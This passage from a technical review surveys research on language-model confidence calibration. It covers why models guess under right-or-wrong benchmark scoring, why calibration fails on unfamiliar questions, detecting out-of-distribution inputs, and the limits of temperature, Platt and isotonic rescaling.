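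To see where the improvement came from, they interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. In one example, the model always answered Cleisthenes, but its confidence dropped when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. Across many questions, calibration improved steadily as the model reasoned. Removing the parts where the model explored alternatives or revisited earlier steps made calibration significantly worse. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped only a little.

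Chat models also improved when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from writing out alternatives and doubts before stating a number, not from the reward. R1-Distill-Qwen, which has the largest improvements in the table, learned to reason through supervised training with log loss on solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1.

Tao and colleagues found a similar benefit on MMLU-Pro. On average, the models that reasoned had much lower ECE and slightly higher AUROC. In the examples they examined closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%.

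*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that letting models reason more makes them overconfident. It varied the amount of reasoning through the prompt, with settings that included a direct answer and a chain of two or three sentences. A few sentences that only argue for an answer may raise confidence without testing the answer, whereas long reasoning often includes checks that can lower confidence. The paper notes that a model's stated confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was. Yoon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Chat models' calibration did not reliably improve as they reasoned and sometimes got worse, but these models did better when examples in the prompt led them to explore alternatives.

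### Marks for guessing

Rewards also affect whether a model answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way most tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

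Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) With a 60% chance of being right and a threshold of 0.75, answering would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. They want to add these instructions to well-known tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

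The paper supports the proposal with theory, a count of benchmarks and the example of exams that deduct points for mistakes, but it doesn't test the proposed scoring on models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) offers indirect support. It found that models with more of this training attempted far more factual questions, and it cites earlier work in which refusals fell sharply. Both results are expected if abstaining earns no reward, but they don't show that penalizing wrong answers would reverse the change.

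Marking may not be the whole problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and other post-training methods have reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, without any change to the tests. A penalty for wrong answers also depends on the model's estimate of its own chance of being right. If a model is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will still answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Using the penalty as a training reward might teach the model to lower its confidence, but adding it to a test would only expose the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest publishing a calibration score next to every accuracy score, which would not change the marking but which they consider compatible with changing it.

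A model's expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure how often it guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first gives those answers with full confidence, then guesses on the other 40 with a stated confidence of 0.1 and gets four right. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The second abstains on the 40 questions it doesn't know, but states a confidence of only 0.7 for the 60 answers it gets right, so its ECE on the questions it answers is 0.30.

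Abstaining can require a model to be less calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala to questions and to replies of "I don't know". A model that fits its training text closely must make some errors. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but it then gives that reply more often than the training text would. Some departure from the base model's probabilities is therefore desirable, as long as the model's confidence in its remaining answers is accurate.

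### A model's own answer and the user's

Kadavath and colleagues observed that a base model's prompt doesn't mark which words the model wrote. The chat format does, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested how this affects confidence. For each of a question's four options, the researchers put the option in either the model's reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the confidence was when the answer was in the model's reply.

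| Confidence score | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Written percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The effect varied greatly between models. For written percentages, it was 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 in Qwen3 30B. It also appeared, usually more weakly, on math problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

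Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for each question should add up to 100%. Depending on the score, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The researchers call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result. However, the models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted all four options. The prompts for written percentages also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The experiment shows that presentation affects confidence, but it doesn't measure how much a model favors an answer it generated itself.

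As a remedy, the researchers recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This lowered ECE on average for all three scores, by 0.098 to 0.261 on MMLU. Much of that improvement follows from the test's design, because three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowers an overconfident score would therefore improve calibration. For the phrases, ECE fell by almost as much as confidence did (0.261 and 0.268). The researchers saw no clear difference in how confidence changed for right and wrong answers, so the remedy may do little to help a user decide which answers to trust.

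### What is known about the newest models

OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4, but this did not become standard practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports, covering GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. Each report contains results from dozens of tests, but none includes calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases of calibration reporting elsewhere.

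Outside researchers have measured the calibration of some commercial models, mostly through the text they produce. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2's written percentages were overconfident. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models had high ECE in the test with 50 sampled answers per question. The first result is about verbalized confidence and the second is about meaning-level confidence, so neither shows how well calibrated the models' token probabilities are.

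Six of the nine models in the review have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can read their token probabilities. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, outsiders can see only what each company's service returns. The P(True) results for GPT-5.2 suggest that OpenAI supplied token probabilities for at least that model. Researchers can't repeat the comparison OpenAI published for GPT-4 when a service returns only text.

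## Why confidence fails on unfamiliar questions

A confidence score that is well calibrated on one set of questions can be badly wrong on another, even if the model has not changed. New questions can differ from the old ones in several ways.

| What changes | Example | Why the score may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Someone checks a score on trivia and then uses it on contract law | The model may know less about law without being less confident |
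| Difficulty | Specialist questions replace licensing-exam questions | Fewer answers are right at the same confidence |
| Format | The lettered options disappear, or the wording becomes unusual | The probabilities depend on wording as well as knowledge |
| Date | The right answer changed after the training data ended | The model favors an answer that used to be right |
| Existence of an answer | "Who was king of France in 1950?" | The probabilities add up to 1 although every name is wrong |
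| Author of the text | The prompt contains sentences the model wrote earlier | The model may treat its own guess as information |

Some of these changes don't make the question look unfamiliar. For example, the question "Which team does Lionel Messi play for?" reads the same before and after he changes clubs, so a program that checks for unusual questions would not catch an outdated answer.

When a question has no true answer, every answer the model could name is wrong, however confident it is. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treated such cases separately and checked only whether the model spread its probability more widely. Asked who was king of France in 1950, a chat assistant can reply that there was no king, but a prompt that lists four kings and asks for a letter doesn't allow that reply. Kadavath and colleagues' base models also did badly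 when "none of the above" was an option.

### Why average calibration does not carry over

Suppose a model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8. Of the questions it gets, 80% are easy, and it answers 95% of those correctly. The other 20% are hard, and it answers 20% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.2=0.80$, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it is then given only hard questions, its accuracy falls to 20% while its confidence stays at 0.8.

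| Share of hard questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.950 | −0.150 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

The model was calibrated overall because, in a particular mix of questions, its underconfidence on easy ones canceled its overconfidence on hard ones. When the mix changes, these errors may no longer cancel, even though the model is no worse at either kind of question.

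A model with a confidence of 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones would be calibrated for any mixture of the two. Next-token training favors this separation because it would lower the average log loss from 0.500 to 0.259 nats. But the model can learn it only if both kinds of question appear in the training text and the network can tell them apart. Confidence is therefore most likely to fail on questions that are rare in the training text or look easier than they are.

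In math tests by Ma, Schell and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had about the same average confidence on GSM8K and GSMHard, despite much lower accuracy on GSMHard, the harder set. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of commercial models exceeded their accuracy on average across varied tasks. They also built a test called LifeEval to measure how calibration changes with difficulty, which a single average can hide.

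### Why the probabilities need not flatten

Next-token training does not guarantee that a model with no information about a question will give every answer the same probability. Outside the contexts in the training text, the probabilities depend on how the network extrapolates.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one class of networks becomes more confident far from its training data. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant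 rate. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, for almost every $x$ one logit pulls away from all the others, so

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha=2$, 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$.

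The theorem does not carry over directly to language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are not piecewise linear, and no text corresponds to multiplying a question by 20. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images either, because pixel values are bounded. They also prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples. Far from those examples, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability. Whether confidence falls on strange inputs can therefore depend on the network's design.

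Experiments with ordinary networks have often found that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on eight datasets with inputs that were increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to move toward a constant, which was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. Most of the datasets contained images, but one contained Amazon reviews, which were classified by a small transformer called DistilBERT. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the networks, so the output depended more on constants learned in training. Some inputs did not follow this pattern, including those deliberately altered to cause errors. The constant can also be a confident prediction. If 90%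 of the training examples had the same label, a network that fell back on this frequency would give that label a probability of 0.9.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that training can change the probabilities a language model assigns to answers when a question is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions and counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct answer a low probability. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each letter. When half of those training answers were B and half were C, the probabilities approached 50% for each of the two.

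The same method worked with "I don't know". Models that learned to give this reply to unfamiliar TriviaQA questions also gave it more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but without tying them to unfamiliar questions, did not show this increase. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so these experiments don't show what happens when the subject or format changes too. They do show that a model can learn to give a flat distribution on unfamiliar questions, and that it can learn a different response just as easily.

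Before large language models became common, Ovadia and colleagues compared many ways of estimating uncertainty in classifiers of images, text and advertising data. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to changed data. When they distorted images in 80 ways, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. Their text classifier was trained to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups. Under most methods, it was least certain about sentences from an entirely different source. But only ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, were consistently less certain about posts from ten other newsgroups than about posts from the original ten. The classifier was a small recurrent network, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

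### Low probability as a warning sign

A language model also gives a probability to the text of the question, but distrusting answers to improbable questions may miss some unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that models that estimate the probability of images can give high probability to images unlike their training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The averages were 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.464 for animals and vehicles, where a lower number means a more probable image. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher probability to animals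 and vehicles.

A later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the most probable inputs are not the typical ones. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, 100 heads in a row is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin. Sequences with about 60 heads are typical because there are so many of them. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

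Language models can have a similar problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarize BBC articles and another to translate between English and French. They tested whether the output's perplexity was higher when the input text was unfamiliar. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalized token score, so higher perplexity means lower token confidence. The AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar text leads to higher perplexity than a random familiar one.

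| Model | Unfamiliar text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit stories | 0.909 |
| Summarization | Everyday dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.851 |
| Summarization | Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 |
| Summarization | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 |
| Translation | Medical text | 0.363 |
| Translation | Information technology text | 0.343 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar text. Confidence fell for text very different from BBC news, but not for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

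In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used text probabilities from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to distinguish newsgroup posts, the familiar text, from sentences in film reviews. The AUROC was 0.008, so the model almost always gave the unfamiliar sentences the higher probability. Length probably explains most of this, because the review sentences are short and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. With full-length film reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

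Comparing two models worked much better. Zhang and colleagues divided the probability from the base model by the probability from a version fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, and the AUROC was 1.000 for both kinds of review. Dividing cancels much of the effect of the text's length and general predictability. The method requires a fine-tuned model, and it detects text that is unlike the fine-tuning data, which doesn't establish whether the model can answer a question correctly. The ratio for a short question alone was also too uninformative, so they combined it with the model's answer. In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned on math problems was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated a percentage of the states and concluded that "the answer is: 30".

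Perplexity averaged over tokens can still be a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared it with the published training data of the model OLMo and found that statements had higher perplexity when their word sequences were rarer in that data.

To study changes of wording with this measure, they added typos to true and false statements, changed the word order, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. For simple statements in their original wording, P(True) from Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation got worse as the wording became less like the training text, and it fell more steeply for P(True) than for classifiers that read the model's internal activations. It also got worse for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original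 form.

Part of the decline may be justified, because heavy typos hide information and automatic translation adds mistakes. But an unusual word order would barely hinder a reader who knew the facts. These models' ranking of true and false statements depended partly on how familiar the sentences looked.

### A model's own text as evidence

The text that a model writes also differs from its training text. During training, every sentence comes from outside the model and may contain information it lacks. The online essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives the example of a physics professor who writes that a numerical method is the state of the art in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the field can infer that the method is probably the best one, and that the professor will keep writing as though it is. Training rewards a language model for making the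 same inferences.

A model makes a mistake if it treats a claim it wrote itself as evidence that the claim is true. Suppose experts who name the best method are right 95% of the time. A model that reads such a claim in an expert's text should have a confidence of 0.95 in it. But if the model wrote the claim itself after giving that method a probability of 0.3, the claim adds no new information, and the model's confidence should still be 0.3. If the model continues as though an expert had written the claim, its confidence will be 0.95 instead.

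The essay argues that instruction tuning makes this worse by training a model to write like an ideal expert, who rarely needs to correct a mistake. Training a model to say "I don't know" at the right times is also harder than training it to give good answers, because annotators have to know which facts the model lacks as well as the facts themselves.

The essay has no experiments, but it is consistent with the extreme P(True) scores that Müller and colleagues found after long answers, and with chat models' extra confidence in answers that appear in their own replies. However, a comment below the essay cites a case where OpenAI's o1 went back in the middle of a calculation to work out a fact it had missed but needed. Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration improved as reasoning models considered alternatives. The essay claims that the problem occurs unless training discourages it,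 so training that rewards checking and revision may reduce it.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model makes the same error in every sample. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 sampled answers, and counted a self-consistent error when all 16 were wrong and had the same meaning. On SciQ, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. An error from a larger model is therefore more likely to be one that repeated sampling cannot expose.

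They then tested how well several scores separated each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |

The low figure for semantic entropy is almost entirely a result of how the researchers selected the errors. They chose errors on which all the samples agreed, so a score based on disagreement could not detect them. The declines in the other two scores are more informative, although neither score falls to chance.

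The samples also used a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely. Suppose the model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would repeat the wrong answer about 21% of the time. At 0.5, they would do so about 83% of the time. The model's original probabilities may therefore have shown some doubt about certain self-consistent errors.

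Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing answers from two models might therefore catch many errors that resampling one model would miss.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how such errors affect a program that abstains when uncertainty is high. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy close to zero. The overall AUROC still looked good at 0.844, but it is a poor measure of how well semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers within this group.

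Suppose 60% of answers have an entropy of exactly zero, and one in five of these is wrong. A program that accepts only answers with zero entropy has an error rate of 20%, and no stricter threshold exists. Phillips and colleagues call such a limit a risk floor. When Ministral 8B answered the biomedical questions in BioASQ, a program using entropy-based scores could bring the error rate down to 15% only by abstaining on nearly all of them.

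The table compares semantic entropy with a form of P(IK) in which a classifier predicts from the model's activations whether the model will answer correctly. The best score depended on the model.

| Model | AUROC on TriviaQA, semantic entropy | AUROC on TriviaQA, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

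Combining the two generally worked better than entropy alone. All four models are small and the answers were short, so larger models might behave differently. The classifier also needs training answers that someone has already marked. Both this study and Tan's found confident errors without using unusual kinds of questions. A shift can make these errors more common, for example by adding more questions about popular misconceptions.

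### Wrong level and wrong order

A confidence score can fail on new questions in two ways. Its values can be too high or too low (a failure of level), or it can stop separating right answers from wrong ones (a failure of ranking). The table shows both failures for a score that was perfectly calibrated on the old questions.

| Confidence | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy after a failure of level | Accuracy after a failure of ranking |
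|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In a failure of level, every score is too high by the same amount. If that amount is 0.30, subtracting it from every score makes the model calibrated again, and the answers with the highest scores are still the most likely to be correct. In a failure of ranking, answers with high scores are no more likely to be correct than answers with low scores. If 40% of the answers are correct, the only correct adjustment is to replace every score with 0.40, which leaves no way to rank the answers.

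The failures can occur separately. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that when the questions changed, the main problem in models trained with DPO was overconfidence, a failure of level. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a confidence before and after reasoning. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, a rival method had lower calibration error (ECE), but CALIBER was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (higher AUROC).

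Ranking can also get worse while calibration stays perfect. One example is the model whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.95 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones. On a set that is 80% easy, its AUROC is 0.875, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. If all the questions are hard, every answer has a confidence of 0.20 and the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the model's confidence only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

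### A test on medical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that look up medical documents only when the model seems unsure. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 questions from each of three sets and measured the model's confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answer letters.

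| Questions | Options | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 3 to 10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist level) | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The documents helped most on the specialist questions, where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. She and colleagues conclude that confidence fails where it is most needed. None of the five corrections they tried raised the AUROC above 0.507.

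They describe the model as well calibrated on the easier sets, but AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, not whether confidence matches accuracy. The model may have been much too confident on the specialist questions, but these results cannot show whether it was.

The near-chance accuracy also limits how high the AUROC could be. The model got 74 of the 500 specialist questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random from ten options, it would have known about 27 and guessed about 47 correctly. No score can reliably rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68. By the same calculation, the limit on the licensing exam is about 0.94. The measured 0.506 is still well below 0.68, so confidence probably failed, but by less than a comparison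 with 0.781 suggests.

In a smaller test with 200 of the specialist questions, the AUROC was about 0.39 for three scores based on letter probabilities and for verbalized confidence. She and colleagues interpret this as a sign that higher confidence goes with wrong answers. But at 15% accuracy, the subset has only about 30 right answers, so chance could easily move the AUROC by 0.1 in either direction. The result for all 500 questions is more reliable. Another table in the paper gives 0.45 for the same score on the specialist questions, a further reason not to read much into values slightly below 0.5.

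She and colleagues also tested the verbalized confidence of five newer models, with 200 questions from each set.

| Model | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MedXpertQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 | 41.0% |
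| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 | 30.5% |

Two of the models ranked their answers poorly even on the licensing exam, so greater difficulty can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 0.542 is very uncertain, though, because it got only eight of those questions wrong. For the other three models, most of the decline had already happened on MMLU-Pro, where they answered 88% to 93.5% of the questions correctly. This suggests that the change of question set or the use of verbalized confidence contributed to the problem, along with difficulty.

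The specialist results for these five models are still stronger evidence of a ranking failure than the headline figure of 0.506. The models' accuracy was 30.5% to 57.5%, far above chance, so lucky guesses explain much less of the poor ranking.

The paper recommends looking up documents for every question when nobody has checked the confidence scores on that kind of question. This is sensible for the specialist set, but it would be nearly as sensible if the scores were perfect. Qwen2.5-32B answered 74 questions correctly without documents, and using documents corrected another 66 answers. With perfect scores, a program could have kept the 74 and gained the 66, for an accuracy of 28%, compared with 26% from always using the documents.

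### Where confidence holds up

Qwen2.5-32B ranked its answers better on MMLU-Pro than on the licensing exam, even though many MMLU-Pro questions had more options. A 2026 study by Hu and colleagues also found that the ranking of answers stays more stable than the level of confidence when the questions change. If so, rescaling could repair many failures on new questions, and the specialist questions are an extreme case.

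Base models have some of the best results. Kadavath and colleagues found them well calibrated on LogiQA and TruthfulQA, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same on SimpleQA. But both studies used favorable formats. The first gave the models lettered options, and the second gave them five solved examples from the same question set. Neither study shows that calibration would hold if the format changed along with the questions.

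Confidence also tends to fall when the new material is very different from the training data. Ren and colleagues' summarization model was less confident in its summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues, and Ovadia and colleagues' classifier was less confident on sentences from an unrelated source. Both models had more trouble with text that was only moderately different, such as articles from another news publisher or posts from other newsgroups. But a large difference doesn't always lower confidence. The translation model was more confident on medical and technical text than on the news it was trained on.

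## Whether corrections work on new kinds of question

Developers who know that a model is overconfident can lower its scores. The simplest method is to recalibrate, fitting a mapping from raw scores to corrected ones on answers they have already marked right or wrong. They can also train a separate predictor of correctness, or retrain the model. All of these methods learn from particular questions, so a correction can fail on new kinds of question, as the original scores did.

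### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the marked answers. A $T$ above 1 lowers the top probability. If option B has a logit of 4 and the other three options have logits of 0, B's probability is 0.948 at $T=1$ and 0.711 at $T=2$.

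Platt scaling adjusts a single confidence score $s$ and has two parameters:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-a\,\ell(s)-b\bigr)}, \qquad \ell(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and $b$ shifts all scores up or down. With $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, the formula is the same as temperature scaling for a question with two options.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It finds the function $f$ that minimizes

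$$\sum_i \bigl(f(s_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s)\le f(s') \text{ whenever } s<s'$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is a staircase that never goes down.

The hundred answers in the first worked example fall into three groups, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 and accuracies of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the group's accuracy. Platt scaling gives almost the same results with $a=0.47$ and $b=0.01$, and because $b$ is close to zero, a temperature of about 2.1 works just as well. The methods differ more when accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence. If the model had got only 12 of the 30 answers at 0.70 right, their accuracy would be 0.40, below the 0.45 of the answers at 0.40 confidence. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give all 50 answers a confidence of 0.42.

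Suppose the next hundred questions are easier, and the original confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 are exactly right for them. The correction still changes those confidences to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. If the groups are the same size as before, this raises ECE from zero to 0.115, the same amount the correction removed from the first hundred.

### What rescaling does to the ranking

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order. The option with the highest probability therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy.

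AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing mapping of the scores cannot improve it. Isotonic regression can raise AUROC slightly on the answers used for fitting, because it merges groups that were in the wrong order. In the example with the merged groups, AUROC rises from 0.693 to 0.700.

Temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because an option's new probability also depends on the other options. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.60 on one question and splits the rest equally among three other options, while on another question it gives its top answer 0.55 and a single rival 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the two top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.53, so the second answer now ranks higher.

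Platt scaling can even reverse a ranking. Ma and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct's P(True) scores on SVAMP, a set of math word problems, and got $a=-0.30$, which means that a higher P(True) leads to a lower corrected confidence. The corrected scores still had an ECE of only 0.032, because the model got 94% of the problems right and almost any high score would have fitted.

Rescaling therefore does little to fix ranking failures like the one on specialist medical questions, where none of five corrections worked. Hu and colleagues treat choosing a score and calibrating it as separate steps, and recommend combining a strong score with an effective correction.

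### Temperatures on new question sets

Researchers were already recalibrating language models before they began using them as general question answerers. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies from 2020, by Desai and Durrett and by Kamath and colleagues. This early work mostly dealt with models that classified text, for example by judging whether one sentence implies another, or that picked an answer out of a passage.

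Jiang and colleagues tested transfer by fitting their corrections on seven sets of science and common-sense questions and applying them to different sets. They used a version of UnifiedQA that they had already trained to compare the answer options. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.057 to 0.049 on new sets of similar difficulty, and from 0.144 to 0.075 on MMLU. They also trained decision trees that used the question's perplexity, the spread of the probabilities and the length of the text. The trees transferred less well than temperature scaling, lowering ECE only to 0.055 and 0.088.

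When they combined temperature scaling with their other methods, the temperature fitted on the original sets was 1.35, which was too high for the new sets, where the best value was 1.13. The higher temperature made the model underconfident where it had been overconfident. But the difference is modest for any one answer. On a question with two options, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.84 at a temperature of 1.35 and 0.87 at 1.13.

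Corrections help less when a model is already well calibrated. For the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, temperature scaling raised ECE on the new sets from 0.034 to 0.036.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* reports a harder test, with four chat models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and two other sets. The researchers fitted the temperature either on Alpaca, a general set of questions and replies, or on multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

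| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

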